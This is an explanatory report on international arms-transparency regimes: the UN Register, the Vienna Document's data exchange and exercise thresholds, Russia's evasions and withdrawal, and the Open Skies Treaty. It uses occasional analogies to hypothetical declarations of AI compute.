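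A mirror comparison can also miss real concealment. In 2017 Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus. The delivery was announced publicly, and the tanks later took part in an exercise, but neither government declared them to the Register or to the OSCE, whose members exchange copies of their Register reports. Wezeman suggests that gaps like this may come from mistakes or from an agreement between buyer and seller to leave a sale out. If two governments agree to do that, the comparison shows no discrepancy, so it works best when at least one side wants the sale known.

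### Can analysts make use of partial reports?

Researchers who use the Register say an incomplete report is much better than none, because they can combine it with other reports, company statements and news coverage. SIPRI's *Arms Watch*, a study of the Register's first year, reconstructed Saudi Arabia's 1992 arms imports from its suppliers' reports.

Half of the exporters' entries for 2017 concerned countries that had not reported. Wezeman found that exporters' entries often gave more detail on numbers than any other source, and some were the first public information about a transfer. France, for example, listed more than 600 armoured vehicles exported to nine countries, in numbers not previously disclosed. Official figures also have an authority that press reports lack, because a government cannot easily disown its own declaration.

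The same method gives a minimum for Poland's tank imports. South Korea declared 84 tanks exported to Poland for 2022 to 2024. The American report for 2023, reproduced in the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025), lists another 30 M1A1 tanks. Poland therefore imported at least 114 tanks in those three years, if both suppliers' figures reflect deliveries.

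But this sum depends on suppliers continuing to report. The United States had filed nothing for 2024 by October 2025 and has since announced that it is leaving the Register. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* warns that without the largest exporters the international reporting systems would be "almost worthless". It adds that France, Italy, Norway and Sweden, once leaders in publishing such data, now publish less.

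Partial reports are also most useful where other sources already exist. Wezeman notes that most of the Register's data is available elsewhere. Tanks and warships are large and companies publicize sales of them, so analysts can often tell when an entry is missing. They have much less evidence when a government leaves out missiles or spare stocks.

Another objection concerns the purpose of the reports. UNIDIR argues that open sources provide some information about arms flows, but only public reporting by states can build genuine trust. If an analyst works out how many tanks a country bought after its government refused to say, the neighbours know more about the tanks but probably trust the government less. The researchers' reply is convincing if the aim is to track the arms trade, but much weaker if the aim is to build confidence between governments.

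### Holdings and home-made weapons

Almost all of this concerns transfers, the strongest part of the Register. The Register is weakest on the arms states already hold and those they buy from their own factories. According to an early UNODA booklet, the 1991 resolution invited states to give background information on their holdings "pending the expansion of the Register". The founders therefore seem to have expected holdings to have a firmer place in it eventually, but reporting them is still optional 35 years later.

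China's Register report for 2010 gives the number of battle tanks it exported to Morocco, 54, but not the number it had itself. Near the top of the United Nations document that reproduces the report, a line reads "Background information provided: no".

India declares its imports in useful detail, but its reports have a similar gap. SIPRI found that India's report for 2014 left out the many Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that Indian factories had assembled from kits or built under licence. Exporters generally don't count kits as transfers, and India doesn't declare its purchases from national production, so the weapons appear in neither the exporter's report nor India's.

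The few governments that give background information also withhold some of it. Wezeman counts Britain and Japan among the world's most transparent countries, but for 2017 both refused on national security grounds to disclose the size of their missile stocks or the missiles they had bought from their own industries.

A compute declaration like the one from the invented country of Norland lists holdings, which are the weakest part of the Register. Suppose Norland's defence ministry reserves 5,000 chips from a cloud company in its own capital. Mirror comparison would not work, because no chips cross a border when the ministry signs the contract and so no other government has a matching figure. Even if the company imported the chips, the exporter's records would name only the company.

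The reasons for secrecy about missiles probably apply to chips too. A total in H100-equivalents is a fairly direct measure of how much computing a government can do, just as a missile stock is a measure of how long it can fight. Analysts would also find it harder to estimate what states leave out, because they can't photograph cloud contracts and the military use of a data centre is much less visible than a tank on a train.

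The most relevant response rate is therefore UNIDIR's count for 2022. Of the 40 states that had reported by that August, four declared domestic purchases. This figure probably exaggerates governments' reluctance, because many of the 40 have little or no arms industry and so had nothing to declare, and the UN had only just proposed a standard form for the information. A firmer request might also have brought in more reports, but a voluntary scheme for AI compute would also only invite governments to report.

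## How does the Vienna Document's exchange of military data work, and why did Russia stop taking part?

The Vienna Document mainly covers the weapons that states already hold, which are the weakest part of the Register. Under this politically binding agreement, OSCE states have sent one another lists of their land and air units every year since the early 1990s, and most still do. Russia closed its territory to foreign inspectors in January 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine, and a year later told the other states that it would not send them its data.

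### The December exchange

The yearly data is due by 15 December and describes each state's forces as of 1 January. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, the version now in force, a government sets out its chain of command down to brigades, regiments and air wings. For each combat unit in its land forces it gives:

- the unit's name and the headquarters above it
- the exact peacetime location of the unit's own headquarters
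- its authorised number of personnel in peacetime
- its tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, helicopters and other major weapons, by type

Governments also exchange technical data and photographs of each type of weapon, which help visiting officers recognise the weapons. A government with no forces to report must tell the others so, which works like a nil report.

A neighbour might learn from the Register that a country imported 40 tanks, and from the Vienna Document data that 31 of them belong to one brigade in one town. Governments accept this level of detail partly because the audience is smaller. They send the data to one another over the OSCE's communications network and don't have to publish it.

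The exchange still has large gaps. It covers only forces in Europe and Central Asia, so the United States and Canada declare the units they station in Europe but not those at home, and Russia leaves out its units in Siberia and the Far East. It also excludes warships, as Miotto notes. States list their missile launchers but not their missile stocks, which governments also tend to withhold from the Register.

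Each state must submit a separate report on defence planning within three months of its government approving the military budget. The report covers defence policy, planned changes to the forces and the budget itself. States with combat aircraft must also invite the others to visit one of their air bases every five years.

### Thresholds for exercises

A list of peacetime locations is of little use if an army can leave them unannounced, so the document also has rules on exercises. A state must give the others 42 days' notice of a large exercise and must invite observers to a very large one. The thresholds are:

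| Forces taking part | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one of these numbers is enough. A state may also hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in any three years.

Two details of these rules turned out to be important. The numbers apply to forces in the same exercise under a single operational command, so exercises under different commanders count separately, even if they happen side by side. A government that orders an exercise without warning its own troops doesn't have to give 42 days' notice. It must still notify the other states when the exercise begins, but it needs to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

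### Inspections, evaluation visits and consultations

States can check one another in two ways. In an inspection, a team of up to four people looks at a chosen area for 48 hours to see whether the host is holding an exercise it should have announced. The host must answer an inspection request within 24 hours. In an evaluation visit, officers go to a unit on the December list and compare its personnel and equipment with what the host declared.

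Quotas limit both. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, whatever its size, or more than one a year from the same country. Three early requests can therefore use up the quota of a country as large as Russia by the spring. The quota for evaluation visits grows with the size of the forces:

visits a state must accept each year = units reported ÷ 60, rounded up, to a maximum of 15

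A state that reports 130 units must accept three visits. If its data is false for 13 of those units, and visitors choose units at random and always notice a false entry, three visits have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the data is false for 65 units, the chance rises to 88 per cent. The visits are therefore better at detecting widespread false reporting than a few misreported units. The host also gets at least five days' warning, which is enough time to move some equipment.

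If a state demands an explanation of unusual military activity and finds the answer unsatisfactory, it can call a meeting with the other state, which must take place within 48 hours, and then a meeting of all participants. A state can also volunteer to host visitors to calm its neighbours. Nobody can compel an answer or rule on who is right.

### How Russia kept its exercises under the thresholds

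Each September Russia holds a major exercise in one of its military districts. In an article on these exercises, NATO (2017) lists the number of troops that the Russian defence ministry announced each year. Sorting the list by whether the Vienna Document covers the district, according to NATO, gives the following:

| Districts | Troops that Russia announced |
|---|---|
| Covered (Western and Southern) | 8,000 (2008), 11,900 (2009), 8,000 (2012), 11,920 (2013), 12,500 (2016), 12,700 (2017) |
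| Not covered (Central and Eastern) | 20,000 (2010), 12,000 (2011), 100,000 (2014), 95,000 (2015) |

All six exercises in the covered districts had fewer than 13,000 troops, the threshold for inviting observers. Three of the four exercises elsewhere exceeded that threshold, two of them many times over. NATO is not a neutral source on Russian exercises, but these are Russia's own figures. It is hard to see a military reason for the army to train with 100,000 troops in the Far East but 12,000 opposite NATO.

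The 2008 figure was below even the threshold for advance notice. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper at the time that officials had understated it to avoid inviting observers. The troops stayed on the Georgian border after the exercise ended on 2 August, and five days later a Russian force of about 40,000 entered Georgia, the kind of attack the rules on exercises are meant to give warning of.

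Russia also held many surprise exercises, known as snap exercises. *Zapad 2017* (The Strategist, 2017), an analysis from an Australian think tank, puts the number at 43 between 2013 and 2017. NATO quotes the chief of the Russian general staff as counting 24, though he meant only the largest. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. According to *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023), Russia often split a large exercise into regular and snap parts, each small enough to avoid observers. Russian officials replied that snap exercises test readiness and that telling other countries about them would defeat the purpose. This is a fair argument for exempting them from advance notice, but it doesn't explain why so many different exercises took place at the same time.

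#### Zapad 2017

Zapad 2017, a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus from 14 to 20 September, shows how the method worked. The two governments announced 12,700 troops, which Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017) breaks down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians sent to Belarus and 2,500 Russians in Russia. The announced equipment was also below the thresholds for observers, with 250 tanks (threshold 300), 430 armoured combat vehicles (500) and 200 artillery pieces (250).

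Belarus formally notified the OSCE of the West-2017 exercise, but Russia did not, on the grounds that only a small part of it would take place on Russian territory. TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017), a report by the Russian state news agency, said that inviting foreign observers was not mandatory because fewer than 13,000 troops were taking part.

Other governments and analysts reached very different numbers:

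| Source | Troops |
|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 |
| The Strategist, after the exercise | about 48,000 |
| NATO's article, after the exercise | 60,000–70,000 |
| RUSI, before the exercise | 65,000–70,000 |
| Polish general staff, before the exercise | about 100,000 |
| Lithuania, before the exercise | 140,000 |
| Ukraine, before the exercise | 240,000 |

The most careful of these estimates is in Igor Sutyagin's *Zapad-2017* (2017), published by RUSI, a London defence institute. Sutyagin matched the announced equipment to known Russian units. The tanks and vehicles due to exercise in Russia fitted one tank regiment, one motorised rifle regiment and a reconnaissance battalion, which together have about 4,700 people rather than the 2,500 announced. Adding the 10,200 announced for Belarus gives 14,900, so by his count the acknowledged units alone were enough to require observers.

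The rest of his estimate is weaker. He expected a whole tank division of about 9,600 people to go to Belarus, because the Russian defence ministry had ordered 4,162 railway wagons, compared with 125 in 2015. Most of that division probably never arrived, since there were about 12,000 troops in Belarus, according to NATO's article. Another 41,000 troops in his total belonged to Russian army corps and airborne forces that trained at the same time, but Russia had not announced their training as part of Zapad.

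Russia and NATO argued mostly about those other troops. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, complained of a discrepancy between what Russia had told the alliance and what took place (Nordwall, 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*). Russia's ambassador to NATO replied that the alliance was counting every military activity in the country. The American analyst Dmitry Gorenburg partly agreed with the ambassador, telling Business Insider that the official count was "probably fairly accurate" and that the trick was to hold other exercises nearby (*Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, 2017).

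Russia may therefore have told the truth about a narrowly defined exercise. But General Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, later undermined this defence by telling an interviewer that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". According to War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, Russia regularly reports a number just below the threshold, and its officials later claim a much larger one.

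Because Russia did not invite observers, outsiders had to guess, and their estimates ranged from 48,000 to 240,000. NATO's article says that Moscow then used the highest estimates to argue that Western fears were absurd.

A rule that required governments to declare AI compute only above a certain size would have the same weakness. If it covered only data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, Norland's defence ministry could split its 18,000 between two sites of 9,000 and truthfully declare nothing. Splitting a computing contract is much easier than splitting an army exercise, because it doesn't involve moving people.

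### Why the rules stayed the same

Governments knew about these loopholes and had tightened the rules before. Under the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, states notified one another of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. By the 1990s they had lowered the threshold to 9,000. The 2011 Vienna Document ended what the OSCE called an 11-year deadlock but did not change the main thresholds. In June 2012 a draft resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly called for lower thresholds, according to the assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

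The participating states had agreed to update the document at least every five years, but the version due in 2016 never appeared. The OSCE works by consensus, so a single state can block a change. After 2014 Russia would discuss an update only if NATO ended its military build-up and what Moscow called its "containment policy". Western governments accused Russia of breaking the existing rules and wanted stricter ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Russian negotiators in 2016 and 2018 preferred to keep the 2011 text, with the small additions that the states had already agreed.

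The German Federal Foreign Office reports that Germany and 33 other states proposed a full package of changes to the Vienna Document in 2019, and that Russia rejected it outright. But a paper from the Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) calls the document one of the few working forms of military co-operation in Europe and recommends ways to update it.

Lower thresholds would have helped only a little, because Russia could have split its exercises into smaller ones. A rule that added up all simultaneous exercises in a region would have been much harder to evade. It would also have exposed more of Russia's forces than Russia was ready to show, which is probably why it would not agree to such a rule.

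### Ukraine in 2014, 2021 and 2022

Russia used a snap exercise to mask troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in early 2014. Ukraine responded by using the Vienna Document provision that lets a state volunteer to host visitors, and asked other OSCE states to send unarmed military and civilian staff, starting in Odesa, to observe military activity on its territory. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, an *Arms Control Today* article, that these visitors could not get into Crimea.

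Other states also used their ordinary inspection rights. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 checks in Ukraine, while 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. Ukraine wanted inspections and could invite as many as it liked, but Russia could refuse any beyond its quota. Inspectors could not work at all in the parts of Ukraine that the government no longer controlled. As a result, they could see most of what Ukraine's forces were doing but little of what Russia's were doing. The blocked visit to Crimea did show that someone there had something to hide, but Russia was already taking the peninsula by then.

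In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, and Ukraine demanded an explanation. Russia refused, insisting that it had no duty to give one. It did accept a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. An inspection lasts two days and covers one area, so inspectors that April could learn something about the troops present but not what the government planned to do with them.

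Russia was less accommodating the next winter. In January 2022 it announced a large joint exercise with Belarus called Allied Resolve. Latvia requested an inspection to find out whether the Russian forces involved were large enough to require notice. Russia refused, citing Covid-19. The Latvian defence ministry pointed out that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from moving a large army at the same time. Russia then said it would no longer host any inspections or evaluation visits, again citing the pandemic.

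On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its forces near the border and in Crimea. Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had not answered and called for a meeting within 48 hours. The invasion began on 24 February.

Rosa-Hernández argues that the document still did some good, because it made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up. That is true to an extent, since Russia had to refuse a specific request from Latvia, under a rule it had accepted, and its excuse was plainly weak. Had the rules been voluntary, Latvia would have had no right to ask. But governments with satellites could already see the troops. They didn't know Russia's intentions, and no inspection could have revealed them. The refusals were an ambiguous warning sign, because a government that was only bluffing would also have wanted to hide how ready its army was.

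### The breakdown of 2022 and 2023

According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Russia permanently retreated from the Vienna Document in March 2022, just after it invaded Ukraine. The data exchange ended later, after several other governments had also cut back their participation.

In July 2022 Czechia suspended its Vienna Document obligations towards Russia, but not towards the other participants. Its reasons are easiest to see in a later statement about a different agreement, the treaty on conventional forces. In *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the suspension of operation* (2023), the Czech ministry said that Russia had long failed to meet its obligations and had undermined European security with a series of steps that culminated in the attack on Ukraine.

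On 16 November, the OSCE forum that oversees the document adopted a decision on carrying out the annual exchange electronically. Ukraine attached an interpretative statement, a formal note recording how a state understands a decision it has not blocked. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1029th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2022) lists the statement under the decision. According to Russian officials, Ukraine used it to announce that it would not take part in the 2023 exchange or send certain routine notices. The obvious reason is that the exchange would have given the location and equipment of its brigades to a country that was firing missiles at them. At the same meeting, delegates could not agree to hold that year's gathering of the heads of their verification centres, according to the OSCE record.

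Russia let the December deadline pass, and on 16 January 2023 the head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, wrote to the chair of the forum that Russia would not provide its data for 2023. Rosa Hernández's article dates the letter to 2022, but this must be a mistake, because Gavrilov cites the Czech and Ukrainian decisions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*, from March 2023, also dates the notice to 16 January.

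Gavrilov's main argument was that any data Russia sent to the group would "for sure end up in the hands" of Czechia and Ukraine. A foreign ministry official, Nikolay Kobrinets, made the same point to TASS and added that Ukraine's army would make use of it. Russia also had a list of smaller complaints:

- 29 states, including the United States, Germany, France and Britain, had sent some notices late
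- Bulgaria, France and Poland had not invited Russians to visit their bases
- the Netherlands had taken Russia off its mailing list for notifications

The American government replied that it was still meeting all its commitments, including sending notices to Russia.

Russia's fear about sharing its data was reasonable, because a list of every brigade's headquarters and equipment is useful to an enemy. Ukraine had the same worry. But the Czech and Ukrainian decisions cannot explain why Russia stopped accepting inspections, because Russia did so six months before the first of them. Russia also started the war that made the data dangerous to share. Rosa-Hernández suggests another motive, that Moscow felt insecure about the strength of its conventional forces. Its army had lost a great deal of equipment in Ukraine by the end of 2022, and accurate data would have shown how much.

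Russia has never formally left the Vienna Document. In August 2022 its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that the document remained in force but had no prospect of being put into practice. In March 2023 its foreign ministry said that Russia did not renounce its obligations and that its next steps would depend on how others behaved. Because the document is politically binding rather than a treaty, Russia can easily stay in it without taking part. Under a treaty, a government usually has to comply, openly violate it or give notice that it will leave.

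### Who still takes part

The other states mostly carried on. An official from a participating state gave Rosa Hernández a count of the returns for 2023, as they stood that February:

| Returns for 2023 | States |
|---|---|
| Sent | 50 |
| Sent late | 4 (Armenia, Mongolia, Poland, Ukraine) |
| Nothing sent for years | 2 (Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan) |
| Refused | 1 (Russia) |

So 54 of the 57 states, or 95 per cent, sent their data in the first full year of the war. Ukraine eventually did so too, despite its announcement in November. By comparison, the Register's latest reporting rate is 37 per cent, and about 64 per cent of the states obliged to report under the Arms Trade Treaty did so for 2024.

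The politically binding Vienna Document did better than the legally binding Arms Trade Treaty, so legal force does not explain this ranking. The Vienna Document's members are mostly European states with professional defence ministries, and many belong to NATO, where officials would notice a missing return at once. Members also get detailed data on their neighbours in exchange for their own. The Register and the Arms Trade Treaty cover many poorer countries that have few officials to write reports and little interest in the result.

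The rate is also a poor measure of coverage. Russia, the one state that refused, has the largest armed forces in the zone, and most of the others joined chiefly to watch it. Without Russia, many of the remaining returns pass between allies who have little reason to fear one another.

By December 2025 little had changed, and Russia was still not taking part. The German Federal Foreign Office reported many inspections and other measures across the rest of the OSCE area, some under bilateral arrangements, and said that Armenia and Azerbaijan applied the document only to a limited extent. The ministry did not say how many states had submitted data, and it was writing eleven days before the deadline for the 2026 exchange, so its account doesn't show how many did so for that exchange.

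Russia gave up little information when it stopped sharing its own data, because as a participant it can still receive returns from any state that hasn't cut it off. If Russia left altogether, Rosa-Hernández notes, its closest ally, Belarus, could pass other states' data on to Moscow. Belarus announced in mid-2022 that it would resume verification. If all the other states cut Russia off, they would remove its advantage but also confirm Moscow's claim that they had abandoned the agreement first.

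### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

For years Russia and NATO countries exchanged similar data under a legally binding treaty. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) two days after the OSCE's forerunner adopted the first Vienna Document. The treaty, which thirty states ratified, set ceilings on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its protocols required the parties to report their holdings and accept inspections. The parties needed the reports to enforce the ceilings, because they had to know what a country held to tell whether it was over its limit.

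Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, a year before the war in Georgia, and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. Many of the remaining parties, including Czechia, then suspended the treaty too, according to the OSCE and the Czech foreign ministry.

Russia stopped complying with the legally binding exchange about 15 years before it abandoned the politically binding one. The most likely explanation is that the treaty restricted it more. The treaty limited how many weapons Russia could have, while the Vienna Document only required it to describe them, and Russia had found ways to keep its largest exercises out of its reports. After 2007 the Vienna Document was the main agreement under which Russia still sent its neighbours regular data on its forces. Until 2021 its neighbours could also photograph those forces from the air.

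## How did the Open Skies Treaty work, and why did the United States and Russia leave it?

The Treaty on Open Skies, the only legally binding agreement of the three, required each party to open its whole territory, including its most secret sites, to observation flights.

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal in May 1989, partly to regain the initiative on arms control from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021). The treaty could take effect only after every state with a quota of eight or more flights had ratified it. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus were among those states, and their slow ratification delayed it until 2002. At its largest it had 34 parties. Kyrgyzstan signed but never ratified.

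### Flights owed and flights allowed

Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make over others. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, so a state that wants to look at its neighbours must let them look back. According to the OSCE, the quotas depend on a country's area and population and on its military, strategic and economic importance. The treaty text reproduced by the Government of Canada gives the original figures:

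| Party | Flights it must accept each year |
|---|---|
| United States | 42 |
| Russia and Belarus (as a group) | 42 |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 12 each |
| Norway | 7 |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (as one party) | 6 |
| Denmark, Poland, Romania | 6 each |
| Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain | 4 each |
| Portugal | 2 |

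These add up to 225 flights a year, and the United States and the Russian group account for 84 of them. By comparison, Russia must accept only three ground inspections a year under the Vienna Document.

A further rule stops a large state from using up a small one's quota:

most flights one state may make over another = half of its own active quota or half of the other's passive quota, whichever is smaller, rounded up

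Spain's quota is four, so no state can make more than two flights a year over Spain. The United States could make at most 21 over Russia and Belarus.

The parties flew far fewer missions than the quotas allowed and spread them unevenly. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, reports that NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another. Of about 100 missions in 2017, Russia flew 42, all of them over NATO countries, including seven over the United States. The United States flew 16 over Russia and Belarus. Ukraine flew eight over its western neighbours and other European states, and shared three more flights over Russia.

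By December 2021 the parties had made 1,580 observation flights, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). Russia made 646 of them (41 per cent), more than any other country, and received 449 (28 per cent).

### From notice to photograph

A flight follows a fixed timetable:

1. The visiting state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, and informs all the other parties at the same time. The host may insist on supplying the aircraft itself.
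2. When the visitors land, the host's specialists inspect the aircraft and its sensors.
3. The visitors hand over their route at least 24 hours before take-off. They may ask to see any point in the country. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and if the two sides cannot agree within eight hours, the visitors can go home without losing a flight from their quota.
4. The aircraft flies with the host's officers on board. It may not circle over one place. Unless both sides agree to an extension, the visitors must complete the flight within 96 hours of their scheduled arrival, and they then have up to 24 hours to leave.
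5. The crew may not transmit images from the air. After landing, both sides seal the film, and officials from both may watch technicians develop it. The host gets a copy.
6. Within seven days of leaving, the visitors send all the parties a report on the flight. Any party may then order copies of the images.

The last step let a country study images of Russia without flying there. It had to pay for the copies, but not for an aircraft and crew.

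The treaty allows four types of sensor. Ordinary cameras and video cameras may have a resolution no better than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Up to 2021 the parties had used only the ordinary and video cameras. A main battle tank is about seven metres long, more than 20 times the 30-centimetre limit, so an analyst can tell it from a lorry and often recognise the type. Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist, explains that the negotiators wanted to allow this level of recognition without revealing technical details such as a tank's antenna.

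The 30-centimetre resolution limit sets a minimum flying height, because a camera records finer detail the lower it flies. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres, so its aircraft cannot fly below 3,000 metres.

Before a party can use a new type of aircraft, the others may examine it and its sensors at a certification event, and all the delegations present must sign. Sensors must be of a kind that every party can buy, so no state can gain an advantage from secret technology. In September 2018 every delegation except the American one signed for two new Russian aircraft. About a week later the United States announced that it was ready to sign, but it gave no public reason for the delay.

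### What a flight adds to a declaration

Suppose a state reports under the Vienna Document that a brigade with 31 tanks is based in a certain town. Its neighbour can believe the figure, ask a ground inspection team to check it, or buy satellite images. Under Open Skies, the neighbour could also fly its own officers and cameras over the town, and the host had no right to keep the town out of view. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted in *The Open Skies Treaty* that the flights let countries without satellites collect information for themselves.

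Spitzer lists the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Türkiye and Ukraine among the parties that wanted the images for this reason. The Baltic states used their yearly mission to observe the neighboring Russian military district, and Poland was interested in Russian forces in Kaliningrad. France, Germany, Italy and Britain used the images to supplement their own satellites and valued the regular contact with Russian officers. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took part mainly by letting others fly over them.

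An Open Skies image is also easier to use in an argument between governments than a satellite image. The host country's officers were on the aircraft, its specialists checked the camera, and it has a copy of the image, so denying what the image shows means rejecting a process it took part in.

The flights were much less useful for detecting surprise moves. The host knew three days ahead that a team was coming and about a day ahead where it would fly, so it could move or cover equipment. As of 2018, the parties had flown only in daylight. Spitzer describes the system as suited to things that change slowly, such as airfields, ports, missile sites and barracks.

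Even so, governments used the treaty in crises. Between April and July 2014, after fighting began in eastern Ukraine, Western states flew about 20 missions over the Russian side of the border. The treaty also allows extra flights if the host country consents. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) describes one that six parties, including the United States, flew over eastern Ukraine after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea. Rammer dates the flight to 2014, but this must be a mistake, because the attack took place in November 2018.

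An aircraft could confirm less about AI compute than about conventional arms. A foreign officer flying over Norland's Eastmere site could see a large building with cooling equipment, but could not see the 12,000 chips inside or tell which ministry uses them.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the refused flight

Both Russia and the United States restricted flights, and each accused the other of breaking the treaty.

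| Restriction | Who called it a breach | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia allowed no more than 500 km per flight over Kaliningrad | United States and other parties | Russia denied any violation |
| Russia allowed no flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia | United States | Russia considers both to be independent states outside the treaty |
| Russia refused part of a flight over an exercise in 2019 | United States | Russia cited flight safety |
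| The United States limited flights over Hawaii, the Aleutian Islands and elsewhere | Russia | The United States said its limits complied with the treaty |

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Spitzer describes Russia's rule there as a limit on the length of flights, though some accounts call it a ban. The treaty sets a maximum flight distance for each airfield, between 5,000 and 6,500 kilometres in Russia and Belarus, and no shorter limit for any particular region. A host can ask for changes to a route because of the weather, the condition of an airfield or a mistake in the plan, but Russia's limit fits none of these grounds.

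Russia's 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad shortened a distance that all the treaty's parties had agreed. Russia could have answered a complaint about secrecy by pointing out that Kaliningrad covers only about 15,000 square kilometres and the treaty lets cameras cover up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft, so a 500-kilometre route could in principle bring most of the region into view. That argument would not explain why one party could shorten the agreed distance on its own.

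The Georgian dispute is harder to settle from the treaty's text. Aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the border with a neighbouring state that is not a party. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as states. If they are states, they never joined Open Skies and Russia was right to keep aircraft away. All the other parties regard them as part of Georgia, which did join, so in their view the rule did not apply. Russia had apparently offered to lift the limit by November 2018, since Spitzer wrote that Washington would keep treating it as a violation until some country had checked that it was gone. The United States still cited it in 2020.

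The refused flight was a joint American and Canadian mission in September 2019. Part of its route would have passed over Tsentr, one of Russia's large yearly exercises. When an activity such as live firing would endanger the unarmed aircraft, the treaty requires the host to describe the danger and then either pause the activity or offer another height, route or time. The host's changes must not prevent the visitors from seeing any point in the country. The American charge looks strong under these rules, unless Russia offered a real alternative. The refusal also mattered because neighbours most want to look during a large exercise.

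In September 2017 the United States announced its own restrictions, to take effect in January 2018. They limited the length of flights and the use of some airfields in the western United States, and Washington described them as "Treaty compliant measures" meant to push Russia back into compliance. Jennings reports in *US formally withdraws from Open Skies treaty* that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, later complained about the permitted range over Hawaii, restrictions over the Aleutian Islands and unreasonable limits on height. The United States had also accused Russia of limiting the length of flights over Kaliningrad. States may sometimes answer a breach in kind, but that would justify the American limits only if Russia had broken the treaty first.

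The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body in Vienna that runs the treaty, decides by consensus, so it cannot rule that a state has broken the treaty unless that state agrees. The consensus rule also let territorial disputes stop the commission's work. From January 2011 to July 2012 it made no decisions because Greece and Türkiye disagreed over whether Cyprus's application should appear on the agenda. In October 2017 Georgia refused to approve the next year's quotas because they included a Russian flight over Georgia. The parties flew no regular missions in 2018, even though the treaty keeps the old quotas in force if the parties cannot agree on new ones for a particular state.

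### The American withdrawal

As late as 2018 the United States seemed likely to stay in the treaty. That May the defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to a senator that remaining was in the national interest. Congress approved money for two new aircraft, on condition that the administration certify it had imposed countermeasures on Russia.

Two years later the Trump administration decided to leave. TRT World's *Why is the Open Skies Treaty, the US just left, so important?* says the final provocation for the president was a Russian flight over his New Jersey golf course in 2017, though the three-year gap makes it doubtful that this was the main reason. According to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*, officials said that Russia was violating the treaty and that the United States could get the same images faster and more cheaply from its own or commercial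 satellites. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Washington would reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance.

| Step | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | 21 May 2020 | 15 January 2021 |
| Formal notice | 22 May 2020 | 18 June 2021 |
| Exit | 22 November 2020 | 18 December 2021 |

Both governments followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, which requires six months' notice and a conference of the parties. The other parties could object during the notice period but could not prevent either withdrawal.

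Rejoining the treaty was harder than leaving it. Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but to rejoin he would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate or a legal argument for bypassing it. By June 2021 the Air Force had sent both of its Open Skies aircraft to a storage yard in Arizona. By contrast, a president could resume US reporting to the UN Register just by having an official fill in the form.

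### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

The American argument was partly right. Spitzer notes that the best commercial satellites now match the treaty's 30-centimetre limit, and the United States also has military satellites. Its two Open Skies aircraft were built in 1961, still used film and often had to abandon missions because of technical faults. RUSI's *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures* concludes that losing the treaty would make little practical difference to the United States or Russia.

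Aircraft still had some advantages over satellites. They could fly under cloud and choose their route. The treaty also permitted infrared scanners, which nobody had yet used but which would have been far sharper than commercial thermal satellites. These advantages were modest for a country with America's satellites.

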